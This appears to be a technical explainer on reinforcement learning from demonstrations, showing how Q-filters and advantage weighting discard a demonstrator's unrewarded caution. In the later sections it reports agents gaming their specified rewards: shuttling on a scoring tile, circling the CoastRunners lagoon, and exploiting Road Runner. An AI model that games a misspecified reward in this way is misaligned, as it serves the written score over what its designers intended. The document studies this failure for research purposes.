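# Demonstrations that carry constraints missing from the reward function

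## Rewards, critics and what demonstrators leave unsaid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. A designer has to write the rule that calculates the reward. In learning from demonstration, a person performs the task and the program imitates them. Robotics researchers now often combine the two methods, using a few demonstrations to get learning started and the reward to improve on them.

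A program that learns from both demonstrations and a reward can lose limits that the demonstrators kept to. People who drive a car or guide a robot arm leave space, wait, or take a longer route, even though nobody wrote these limits into the reward. Judged by the reward alone, this behaviour is just slow, so a program that learns to increase its reward will tend to drop it.

### States, actions and values

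The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent acts, a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

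A reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth 0.366 at the start if γ is 0.99, and about 0.006 if γ is 0.95. Discounting therefore favors reaching the reward sooner, even when the designer never mentions speed.

A critic is a learned function that predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = E[ G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, train their critic in the standard way. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, they compute a target y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) and adjust the critic to reduce the squared error (Q(s,a) − y)². The policy shifts towards the actions the critic rates highest. Only r provides new information about what counts as good, so an event that changes neither the present reward nor any later one does not affect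 the values the critic learns, however accurate the critic becomes.

### Why add demonstrations

Many robot tasks have a sparse reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 for everything else. These rewards are easy to write, but a learner that explores at random rarely reaches them. In one of the tasks that Nair and colleagues simulated, a robot arm had to lift a block to a target in the air, and it received −1 at every step unless the block was within 5 centimetres of the target. Random movements almost never grasp a block. A learner without demonstrations failed completely, even with a technique that relabels failed attempts as successes at whatever position the block reached. With 100 demonstrations, which people recorded in virtual reality, the learner solved the task. Similarly, *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports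 that, with a reward only for completion, policies that explored at random never succeeded on any task except in-hand manipulation.

The simplest use of a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. The program receives pairs of states and demonstrated actions and minimises the distance between its own action and the demonstrator's:

L_BC = Σ_i ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖²

No reward appears in this formula. The clone is trained to copy whatever the demonstrator did, regardless of the reason. But small errors take it into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy, so the errors compound. Reinforcement learning can correct this through practice, and even one demonstration saves a good deal of searching. *Fill in the Blanks* (Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025) gives an example with a grid of nine cells and four possible moves in each. A learner that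 starts with no information picks a wrong move 75% of the time. Setting its starting values from a single demonstration through five of the cells cuts that to 37.5%.

Recent systems need few demonstrations. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) clones a policy from 20 demonstrations, freezes it, and then learns a correction that the robot adds to each cloned action. A critic scores the combined action, while a cloning term pulls the correction towards what a human operator did. On five real manipulation tasks, this method beat the rival online methods after ten minutes of practice, and it also beat pure imitation from 100 demonstrations. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, which typically needs 20 to 30 demonstrations and reached 100% success on nearly all its tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world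 training.

HIL-SERL's policies also finished sooner than policies that only imitated people, because with γ below 1 an early reward is worth more than a late one. Speed is presumably desirable when assembling a timing belt, but discounting penalizes slowness equally whether it comes from clumsiness or care.

### The reward as written and the reward as meant

Telling the two kinds of slowness apart takes two reward functions. The specified reward, R~, is the one on which the learner actually trains; some papers call it the proxy reward. The true reward, R, is what the designer wants, including everything left unwritten. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a similar notion, a reward function that fully specifies the agent's task in the setting where it will work. The difference between them is the omitted cost, C, the harm or rule violation that the true reward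 counts and the specified reward leaves out:

R(s,a) = R~(s,a) − C(s,a)

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that must push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible, with a rug in between. The robot's model covers time and movement but not the dirt that the box leaves on the rug. Suppose for illustration that delivery gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.98, and the route over the rug takes six steps while the route around it takes eight. The specified return is then 0.886 for the rug route and 0.851 for going around, a difference of 0.035 in favor of the rug route. If the dirt lowers the true return by 0.1 after discounting, the rug route's true return is only 0.786, and going around is better.

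The size of C matters as well as its existence. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a user might accept some dirt if avoiding the rug took ten times as long. By the same arithmetic, a sixty-step detour returns about 0.30, so crossing the rug earns more even under the true reward. A person who walks around the rug in a small room may well walk over it in a corridor, where the detour is longer.

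### Costs with a budget

Some limits do not trade against time in this way. The constrained Markov decision process handles them by keeping the cost out of the reward and giving it a budget d of its own:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R~(s_t,a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(s_t,a_t) ] ≤ d

This budgeted version is the most common of several. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a separate limit at every time step. A standard way to solve the budgeted version is to train on the reward minus λ times the cost, and to raise the weight λ whenever the policy's cost exceeds the budget. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this method as a building block. The subtraction above, R~ − C, has the same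 form, with the weight folded into C.

A positive budget sets a soft limit. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, consider it appropriate for things like battery use or wear, where some cost is acceptable as long as it stays low on average. But an acceptable average can include episodes with very high costs. Safety Gymnasium, a common set of test tasks, is often run with a budget of 25. Ignoring discounting, a policy that incurs no cost in nineteen episodes and a cost of 500 in the twentieth meets that budget exactly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) both start from this weakness, that the constraint can hold in expectation while single actions or whole trajectories break the limit.

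A budget of zero makes the limit hard. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if no episode incurs a cost. The cost function then works as a list of forbidden states and actions, which is how *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) treats it. A robot that must not hit the people it works beside needs this kind of limit.

Hard or soft, the formula only helps once somebody has written C down.

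### A bell, a merge and a vase

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm press a bell. The reward was 1 for a successful press and 0 otherwise, with no term for safety. People press such a bell from above, since a push from the side can tip it over. The safety limit came from the human operator, who took over whenever the arm strayed towards an unsafe approach. Policies trained without a signal for the operator's preference tended to rush into contact and often slid sideways near the pressing surface.

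The same kind of care can belong to R~ in one laboratory and to C in another, depending on what the designers thought to write into the reward. One of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks was to fit a lid into an opening, one edge first and then the other. The researchers foresaw that forcing the lid straight in might damage the parts, so they counted it as a failure.

When a reward function leaves out courtesy, the omission is harder to spot because nothing breaks. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) simulated a car whose cost function covered its own safety, speed, comfort and progress. The car merged into a small gap, making the driver behind brake, and at an intersection it turned left at once in front of an oncoming car. The researchers then added a courtesy term for the extra cost that the car's plan imposes on the other driver, compared with, for example, the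 cost to that driver if the car were not there. With enough weight on this term, the car left a larger gap when merging and waited in the middle of the intersection until the other driver had passed.

Human drivers seem to weigh something similar. Sun and colleagues took 153 real lane changes on a Californian motorway, fitted cost functions with and without the courtesy term to 100 of them, and tested both on the other 53. The courteous model came much closer to what drivers had done in those 53 cases, which is better evidence than a closer fit to the training data, since an additional term nearly always improves that. The drivers' demonstrations contain a cost that the selfish function lacks, whether they were being kind or just trying to avoid being honked at.

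The third case is an avoided side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired, unmodelled effects that an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones, such as the dirty rug. In the best-known example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that going around takes only a little extra time, but even that small saving is enough reason to break the vase when the reward includes no penalty for it. A person moving the same box would walk around the vase without being told to.

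### Why nobody writes it down

People leave out some constraints because they seem too obvious to mention. Kim and colleagues give the example of asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would not tell the friend not to break your plates, and for the same reason you might forget to tell a household robot. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about driving, where "minimise travel time" is a sensible instruction to a human driver, who already knows about traffic rules and pedestrians.

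In other cases the designer knows about the limit but cannot turn it into a formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a reward for driving would have to measure: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer must then combine these into one number, and anything left out has no effect on the reward. The paper reviews 19 publications and finds flaws in nearly all their reward functions.

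Adding rules of thumb for caution to the reward is also risky. Knox and colleagues judged that the reward included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, in 13 of the 19. One such function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was acting unpredictably. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) say that experts in many fields cannot express their constraints, because the constraints are part of their skill. If that is right, even a diligent designer cannot write those constraints into R~, and watching the expert is the only way to learn them.

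Designers can also leave things out of a reward because they never thought of them, even when they are well-meaning and fairly careful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers who make the reward work in the training scenarios they pictured, after which the agent meets a new kind of terrain. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every kind of "vase" in advance, from electrical sockets to the walls of the room. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) traces side effects to models and objectives that cover only part of what the agent affects in its environment.

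A demonstrator can sometimes supply a constraint that the designer overlooked. Anwar and colleagues describe a world with two bridges and a lion on the shorter one. The simulator contains no lion, so a policy trained there takes the short bridge. The human expert has seen the lion and takes the long one, so a learner that follows the expert avoids the lion despite the designer's oversight. If the expert had never come across the lion, the demonstrations would have given the learner no reason to avoid the short bridge.

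Demonstrations can carry information about C, but the critic learns from R~ alone. Cloning every demonstrated action preserves the demonstrator's caution, but also their clumsiness, and Nair and colleagues found that it stops the learner from improving much on the demonstrator. They introduced the Q-filter, which applies the cloning loss only where the critic assigns a higher value to the demonstrated action than to the learner's own. The critic therefore determines which demonstrated actions the learner clones, which raises the question of what happens to the information about C.

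## How comparing values discards demonstrated caution

The Q-filter loses the information about C when it compares two values. Nair and colleagues built the filter to handle clumsy demonstrations, and they had many. People dropped blocks, and in a task that required sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. Fumbling a block and going around a rug both lower the return that the critic predicts, so the filter treats them alike.

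### Inside the Q-filter

The method stores the learner's own steps in a replay buffer and the human steps in a demonstration buffer, both recorded as state, action, reward and next state. For each update, the program draws 1,024 steps from the replay buffer and 128 from the demonstration buffer, and trains the critic on all of them. From the demonstrations, the critic learns only how much specified reward followed each action. The simulated arm receives 50 commands a second, so a demonstrator who spends two seconds on a careful approach adds a hundred steps with a reward of −1 to the critic's training data.

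The 128 demonstrated steps also go into the cloning loss, which now has an additional factor:

L_BC = Σ_i ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖² · 1[ Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,π(s_i)) ]

The indicator factor 1[…] is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For each demonstrated state, the program compares the critic's value for the person's action with its value for the action the current policy would take. If the person's action has the higher value, the distance between the two actions counts towards the loss and the policy moves towards the person's action. Otherwise that step adds nothing to the loss.

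The critic also influences the policy throughout training. Nair and colleagues gave the average cloning loss a weight of 1 and the critic's term a weight of 0.001. The two terms have different units, so the ratio is only a rough guide to their relative strength, but the indicator evidently switches a strong influence on and off. When the indicator is off, nothing keeps the policy close to the demonstration.

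The paper uses the filter to "account for the possibility that demonstrations can be suboptimal". Suboptimal here is relative to the specified reward, which depended only on whether the object was within 5 centimetres of its goal. There was no penalty for gripping too hard or for swinging the arm close to other things on the table. By this standard, a demonstrated action is a mistake whenever another action would bring the block to its target sooner.

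That is a reasonable standard for stacking blocks in a simulator. Without the filter, the learner took longer to master a tower of three blocks. Results on taller towers were mixed, possibly because the reward there gave credit for each block in place and the learner relied less on the demonstrations. That reward also made a form of caution worthwhile, since knocking over the tower lost the credit already earned. A learner trained without the cloning loss picked up this caution from the critic alone and was more timid than the human demonstrators. It added one block and then stopped, because another attempt might bring the tower down.

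The filter can also remove carelessness. In *SCAPE*, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) trained simulated and real robot hands to handle fragile objects, starting from 25 demonstrations that ignored fragility, for example by commanding the gripper to close fully. The reward penalized force, so the critic gave the crushing grips a low value and the filter stopped the learner from copying them. Without the filter, the learner kept breaking the object during training. If the researchers had left force out of the reward and used gentle demonstrations, the same comparison could have removed the gentleness.

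### When an override does harm

An override occurs when the learner sets aside the demonstrated action because its critic rates another action higher. Whether the override does harm depends on two quantities, and the filter computes only one.

Suppose the learner behaves the same way after either action, following some fixed policy. The value of an action is an expected sum of rewards, and at every step R = R~ − C, so the value splits in the same way:

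Q_R(s,a) = Q_R~(s,a) − Q_C(s,a)

Q_C is the total omitted cost to expect after taking action a. Now let D be the learner's lead under the specified reward, and ΔC the omitted cost that its action adds:

D = Q_R~(s,π(s)) − Q_R~(s,a_demo)

ΔC = Q_C(s,π(s)) − Q_C(s,a_demo)

Subtracting one from the other gives the true effect of the override:

Q_R(s,π(s)) − Q_R(s,a_demo) = D − ΔC

The override does harm exactly when ΔC is greater than D. Costs that both actions incur cancel out, so the result depends on how much danger or damage the learner's choice adds, not on how dangerous the task is overall.

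A robot at a fork must choose between two routes and cannot switch afterward. It earns 10 on arrival and loses 1 for each step, without discounting. The shortcut takes four steps and crosses a rug, which the robot will dirty. The demonstrator took the other route, which takes seven steps.

| | Shortcut over the rug | Demonstrated detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 7 |
| Value under R~ | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
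| Omitted cost | 5 | 0 |
| Value under R | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 |

Early in training, before the robot has found the shortcut, it may wander at the fork. The critic then assigns the demonstrated action a higher value, and the robot learns the detour through cloning. At some point the robot crosses the rug while exploring and arrives in four steps. The critic learns the value 6, the policy shifts to the shortcut, and from then on the filter drops the detour because its value is only 3. This change raises the robot's specified reward by 3 but lowers its true reward by 2.

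If the dirt carries a penalty of only 2, the true values are 4 for crossing and 3 for not crossing, so the robot is right to cross. The override becomes harmful once the omitted penalty, C, exceeds 3. The filter makes the same decision either way because its calculation does not include C. Experiments with learners trained only on reward have measured how large such penalties can be.

A small lead is especially easy to overturn. If crossing the rug saved a hundredth of a step, any omitted penalty above 0.01 would make the override harmful, and the filter would still carry it out. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) provides some evidence that small leads are common. It studies a family of methods, including the Q-filter, that clone only recorded actions with a positive advantage, meaning a higher value than what the policy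 would do on average. The critics typically gave a negative advantage to more than half of the recorded actions, and in some cases to 90%, and most of the estimates were close to zero. The data came from simulated robots at various stages of training, so many of the actions were rightly rejected. Human demonstrations may look different, but if the leads are similarly small there, a slight omitted penalty would be enough to make many overrides harmful.

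### Why a better critic does not help

Most criticism of the Q-filter is about a different problem, errors in the critic's values. Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, point out that the policy is trained to maximise the critic's output. Early in training, when that output is still unreliable, the policy therefore finds actions whose values the critic overestimates, and these seem better than the demonstrator's. In their tests, the demonstrator was a hand-written controller. The original filter accepted few of the controller's actions at first and later settled at around 30 to 50%, whether the controller was good or bad.

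In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared the filter with a cloning loss that fades out during training. On a simulated four-legged robot, the filter scored 1,810, compared with 4,704 for the fading loss. The filter also did worse on the two other robots they tried. They suggest this was because the critic made early misjudgements and the filter lacked a smooth transition from copying to practice.

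Critic error can also have the opposite effect. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained policies only on fixed sets of recorded data and found that the critic tended to overestimate the value of poor recorded actions relative to the policy's own. Their method copied more of these poor actions as training went on.

All of these are failures to estimate the return under R~. Engineers can reduce them by training several critics and averaging their estimates, or by collecting more data. *QF3* (2026) describes a robot-learning method that uses the critic only close to actions in the replay buffer, where its estimates are more reliable. Outside that region, the policy moves back towards the recorded action.

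None of this helps at the fork, where the critic correctly values the shortcut at 6 and the detour at 3 under the specified reward. Suppose the critic's estimate of that difference of 3 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The estimate then has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, and the filter keeps the detour, which protects the rug by accident. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 1, this happens only about 0.13% of the time.

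The restriction in *QF3* might slow the loss of demonstrated caution. For example, a robot might pass people at the demonstrated distance of one metre, although passing closer would be quicker. Near the recorded action, the critic's gradient still points towards the person. As the robot's own, slightly closer passes enter the replay buffer, the region in which the method uses the critic can move with them.

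The usual checks will not reveal the problem. The critic's predictions will match the robot's actual returns, because neither accounts for the rug. Testing on held-out data, adding a second critic or training for longer will not help, because each still relies on the same R~. To change the decision at the fork, something has to supply information about C, or the designer has to make the critic deliberately inaccurate, for instance by training it to assign lower values to undemonstrated behaviour.

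### Losing caution one step at a time

The example assumed that the robot could not switch routes. In most real tasks it can change course at every step, so the value of an action depends on the policy followed afterward. The critic's training target, r + γQ(s′,π(s′)), uses the learner's own policy for every later step. Q(s,a_demo) is therefore the value of taking the demonstrator's action once and then following the learner's policy rather than the demonstrator's.

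Suppose the robot can turn onto the rug after the first step of the detour, and crossing from there takes four more steps. Past that point, a wall keeps it on the detour. The learner's policy is to cross at the first opportunity. At the fork, the specified value of the shortcut is still 6. The demonstrated step is worth 5, because the critic calculates its value as if the robot will then cross the rug anyway. After that step, crossing is worth 6 and staying on the detour is worth 4.

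The learner's lead of 3 is split into a lead of 1 at the fork and 2 at the next step. In general, without discounting or chance, the leads at all the steps of a demonstration add up to the difference between the learner's return and the demonstrator's. If a person waits one second for somebody to pass, and the robot acts 50 times a second and loses 1 for each step, the wait consists of 50 decisions, and the learner leads by 1 in each. Any positive lead is enough for the filter to drop a decision, so it can drop all 50.

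Looking at one decision at a time can also hide the harm. At the fork, both actions end with a dirty rug, given what the learner does next, so ΔC is 0 and this override looks harmless. In true reward, the shortcut is worth 1 and the demonstrated step followed by the learner's policy is worth 0. The demonstrated step helps only if the learner completes the whole detour, which is worth 3.

This would happen at first even if the reward included the dirt, but training would then correct it. At the second decision, staying on the detour would be worth 4 and crossing only 1, so the filter would keep the demonstrated action and the learner would copy it. The value of the first step would then rise to 3, above the shortcut's 1. Without the dirt in the reward, staying on the detour is still worth 4 but crossing is worth 6, so the value of the first step is not corrected.

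Bøhn and colleagues proposed a different filter, which compares the learner's value with the value of following the demonstrating controller to the end. They estimate the controller's value with a separate value function, which they train on its behaviour and then leave fixed. In simulated pick-and-place with a controller that never failed, the learner copied a large share of the controller's actions and succeeded considerably more often than with the original filter. They acknowledge the drawback that when two whole courses of action differ in value, it is unclear which action deserves the credit. On the rug, their filter would compare the whole detour with the whole shortcut. If the reward included the dirt, the filter would correctly favour the detour immediately, 3 against 1, but under the specified reward it compares 3 with 6 and drops the detour.

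A recent method for real robots has the same limitation. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) trains a critic on the returns that actually followed each recorded sequence of actions, including those where a person took over the controls. A good correction is therefore credited with its whole outcome. The policy then imitates either its own action or the recorded one, whichever has the higher value. On a task of picking up a USB plug and inserting it, the robot reached 99% success within 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours.

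The training data do not mark which actions came from a person. This is convenient for the engineers, but it means that a human takeover is treated like any other recorded action. If an operator steps in because the arm is about to scrape something that the reward leaves out, the correction is favored only if it scores higher on the specified reward than the policy's own action.

### Soft weights and careless demonstrators

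The filter makes an all-or-nothing choice, and a natural alternative is to give each demonstrated action a weight that falls gradually as its advantage falls. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, use exponential weights, and Wang, Novikov and colleagues tested them alongside a yes-or-no filter. The method aims for a policy proportional to

π_data(a|s) · exp( A(s,a) / β )

where π_data is how often the recorded data contain the action, A is its advantage, and the temperature β controls how sharply the weights fall. At the fork, the detour trails the shortcut by 3. With β equal to 1, it keeps exp(−3) of the shortcut's weight, or about 5%.

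A higher temperature keeps more of it, 37% if β is 3. But the temperature applies to every recorded action, clumsy or careful, and researchers usually choose it by looking at the return under R~. The choice can greatly affect that return. Grigsby and Qi found that changing one scaling constant in the exponent from 3 to 10 cut a simulated hopping robot's score from 3,622 to 26. Researchers who tune for return have no reason to choose a temperature that also protects a rug.

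These methods can only reweight actions that the data contain. In a simplified setting with finitely many states and actions, Wang and colleagues prove that their method stays within the recorded actions. If every demonstrator goes around the rug and the robot never practises, the data contain no crossing to copy. The shortcut has to come from the learner's own exploration or from a less careful demonstrator.

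One or two careless demonstrators are enough to make a policy discard the caution the others showed. Suppose eight out of ten demonstrators go around the rug and two walk across it. The average value at the fork is 3.6, so the detour has an advantage of −0.6 and the crossing an advantage of +2.4. A policy that starts as an average of the ten and clones only actions with a positive advantage will copy the two who crossed. With exponential weights and β = 1 instead, the detour's share falls from 80% to about 17%. Larger and more varied collections of demonstrations are more likely to include someone who took the shortcut.

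The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents filtering and weighting as a common way to learn from demonstrations of uneven quality, and describes keeping only the high-quality ones, as measured by reward. *Critic Regularized Regression* illustrates the idea with a wandering path to a goal, from which the filter removes the actions that lead away. Removing them is correct because the task is to arrive as fast as possible, but a robot's deliberate detour around a rug would look much the same in such a drawing.

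Large robot models use similar comparisons. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Its first stage of training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A value function predicts how many steps remain until success, and each action is labelled according to its advantage under that function. The paper describes advantage-weighted methods as a kind of filtered imitation and objects that they discard or play down much of the data. Its own model trains on all the data, with the label as an additional input, so that engineers can later request the better actions. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robot's throughput. This approach keeps the slow actions in the training data, but the value function measures progress towards completion, so a careful pause that only delays completion counts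 against the action, and the model learns to associate the pause with the worse label.

### Giving the demonstrator a margin

A more direct way to protect demonstrated behaviour is to drop the cloning loss only when the value of the learner's action exceeds that of the demonstrated action by more than some tolerance. At the fork, a tolerance of at least 3 keeps the detour, but it also keeps every demonstrated mistake that lowers the value by up to 3.

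| Demonstrated behaviour | Learner's lead D | Omitted cost the learner would add | Original filter | Tolerance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going around the rug | 3 | 5 | Drops it, true loss of 2 | Keeps it |
| Dropping a block and picking it up again | 3 | 0 | Drops it, true gain of 3 | Keeps it, gives up the gain of 3 |
| Waiting a long time for a person to pass | 8 | 50 | Drops it, true loss of 42 | Drops it, true loss of 42 |

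Using a tolerance amounts to assuming that every departure from the demonstrator adds the same omitted cost. If ΔC were 3 everywhere, overriding the demonstrator only when D exceeds 3 would be exactly right. In practice, ΔC is zero for most fumbles and very large for a few kinds of caution, so no single tolerance works for both.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, used a filter of this type in a system that decides when to ask a person to take over from the robot. They wanted faster learning and were not trying to preserve caution. Their rule keeps the cloning loss when

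Q(s,a_demo) > Q(s,π(s)) − ε·|Q(s,π(s))|

Setting ε to 0 gives the original Q-filter. With that setting, the program discarded most of the demonstrations in a block-pushing task and learned more slowly. The experiments used an ε of 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot.

Because this tolerance is a fraction of the value, its size depends on things unrelated to caution. At the fork, where the shortcut is worth 6, an ε of 0.1 gives a tolerance of 0.6, and the filter drops the detour. Only an ε above 0.5 would keep it. If the designer raises the reward for arriving from 10 to 100, the two routes are worth 96 and 93. They still differ by 3, but the tolerance is now 9.6, so the filter keeps the detour even though the rug and the route have not changed.

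In Rigter and colleagues' navigation tasks, the tolerance ε can be read more simply as a permitted delay. The robot had to drive through a gap or a partly closed door and was rewarded only for getting through. The discount factor was 0.99, so each step of delay multiplied the value by 0.99. With an accurate critic, an ε of 0.02 allows a delay of two steps, and an ε of 0.1 allows ten. The longest episodes lasted 50 steps.

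That limit applies to each decision separately. A robot that copies a person's habit of driving at half speed near other people falls about half a step behind with each action. That is within even the smaller tolerance, so the cloning loss stays on for the whole slow stretch. Choosing a route that takes eleven steps longer exceeds even the larger tolerance at the fork, so the filter discards that choice. Caution or dawdling spread over many small decisions is therefore more likely to pass the filter than caution that depends on one large decision.

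Wang and Wang considered and rejected both a margin for their selection rule and soft weights. They argue that soft targets keep pulling the policy back towards recorded actions even after it has learned better ones. This objection is sound if the policy's actions are better under R, but if they are better only under R~, the pull may be the only thing keeping the robot off the rug.

Rigter and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it gradually. This seems sensible for fumbles, since the learner gets plenty of guidance while its critic is poor and more freedom once the critic improves. But if ε falls to zero, the robot crosses the rug, because it is then using the original filter with an accurate critic.

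## What experiments show when learners outscore cautious demonstrators

Whether overriding a careful demonstrator does harm depends on both the specified reward and the cost it omits. Papadopoulos and Vouros measured both in simulation. A person steered robots through four tasks by keyboard and avoided the hazards. Standard reinforcement learners trained on the same tasks with a reward that did not include the hazards.

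### Four tasks with an unwritten cost

The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, which records task reward and safety cost separately. In Goal, the robot must get past several obstacles. In Circle, the only limits are boundaries it must not cross. In Button and Push, a simulated car must interact with objects and avoid hazards. The human demonstrator recorded 40 trajectories for each task and never incurred a safety cost.

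The main learner in the comparison was soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained it with three random seeds, ran 40 test episodes after training, and averaged the results. The last column of the table shows SAC's extra cost divided by its extra reward.

| Task | Human reward | Human cost | SAC reward | SAC cost | Extra cost per extra point of reward |
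|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.39 | 0 | 27.47 | 49.15 | 3.1 |
| Circle | 24.28 | 0 | 58.81 | 392.20 | 11.4 |
| Button | 14.11 | 0 | 19.49 | 299.27 | 55.6 |
| Push | 7.46 | 0 | 1.50 | 245.36 | SAC earned less |

SAC earned about 2.4 times as much reward as the person in Goal and Circle, and 38% more in Button. Judged by reward alone, the person is a mediocre driver. In Goal, SAC's lead would add up to about 16 points over a whole demonstration.

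How much harm this does depends on how bad a unit of cost is, which the separate reward and cost figures don't specify. In Goal, the person's driving is better under the true reward if a unit of cost outweighs a third of a point of reward. In Button, it only has to outweigh a fiftieth of a point, because SAC gained very little reward for the hazards it ran into.

In Push, by contrast, the person scored higher on the reward and also incurred no cost, so the missing constraint cannot explain SAC's low score. SAC did not learn to earn the reward that was available. A Q-filter might help in this task. The learner's leads would add up to about −6, so an accurate critic would have to prefer the person's action at some decisions, and copying those actions could teach the learner some of the person's caution as well as the skill. That protection would weaken if the learner later became good at pushing.

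Results from a second algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also suggest that the learner's skill matters. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran PPO in two configurations. Both outscored the person in Goal and Circle, but in Button they earned only 11.70 and 11.71, less than the person's 14.11, while incurring costs of 460 and 432. Only SAC, the stronger learner, outscored the careful person in Button. That lead is less certain than its leads in Goal and Circle, because the person's scores in Button had a standard deviation of 5.67, slightly more than the lead.

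One PPO configuration had an average cost of 250 in Circle, with a standard deviation of 218 across the three seeds. Some of its runs were evidently much safer than others, although the reward did not favor safer behavior.

Caution may not explain all of the person's deficit, since a keyboard is a crude way to steer a robot. Papadopoulos and Vouros kept recording until they had 320 trajectories each for Goal and Push. The person's average rose from 11.39 to 12.42 in Goal and from 7.46 to 8.96 in Push, still without any cost. The last 160 trajectories in Goal must therefore have averaged about 13.1, which is still less than half of SAC's score.

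Practice evidently closed only a little of the gap. The study can't show how much of the rest was due to caution, because it has no run in which the same person drove the course while ignoring the hazards. A learner might recover several of the 16 points in Goal by steering more smoothly, without going any nearer to an obstacle.

### Laps, lagoons and a score exploit

Anwar and colleagues built a small test track where an agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise around a rectangle on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent receives a reward of 3 whenever it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers wanted it to drive laps, and the expert does. An agent trained on the reward alone earned more than the expert by stepping back and forth on a single dollar tile, so clumsiness cannot explain the expert's lower score.

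Stepping off a dollar-sign tile and back on takes two steps, so in a 200-step episode the agent can collect 3 points 100 times, for a total of 300. If, for illustration, one tile in ten has a dollar sign, driving laps for 200 steps earns only 60 points.

Anwar and colleagues did not use a Q-filter here, but its effect on the expert's demonstration can be worked out. If the learner already shuttles around one dollar tile, the expert's action of driving off that tile ties with the learner's own, because the learner can turn round and collect the same reward two steps later either way. The filter requires a strictly higher value, so it rejects the expert's action. One tile further on, the expert continues where the learner would turn back. Continuing for one step before turning back delays every later reward by two steps and loses exactly 3 points, the value of one visit. The critic correctly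 gives the expert's action a lower value, so the filter drops the lap.

Driving laps is the task itself, so leaving it out of the reward is a larger omission than a forgotten safety margin. The same thing happened in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% higher on average than human players without needing to finish the course.

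The paper's lesson is that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the environment. Points for hitting targets are harmless on a course where the targets lead towards the finish. In CoastRunners, the problem came from the position of three targets in a lagoon, which is not part of the scoring rule. Human players could have circled the same lagoon but mostly raced, presumably because they knew that the aim of a race is to reach the finish.

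The agents in these two cases learned without demonstrations. An older case, from the Atari game Road Runner, is more relevant because the learner had human games to copy. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in this game through an exploit that "differs greatly from human play". The demonstrations were five games played by a person, 5,574 steps in total.

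| Player | Road Runner score |
|---|---|
| Person, worst game | 8,400 |
| Person, best game | 20,200 |
| Imitation only | 8,795 |
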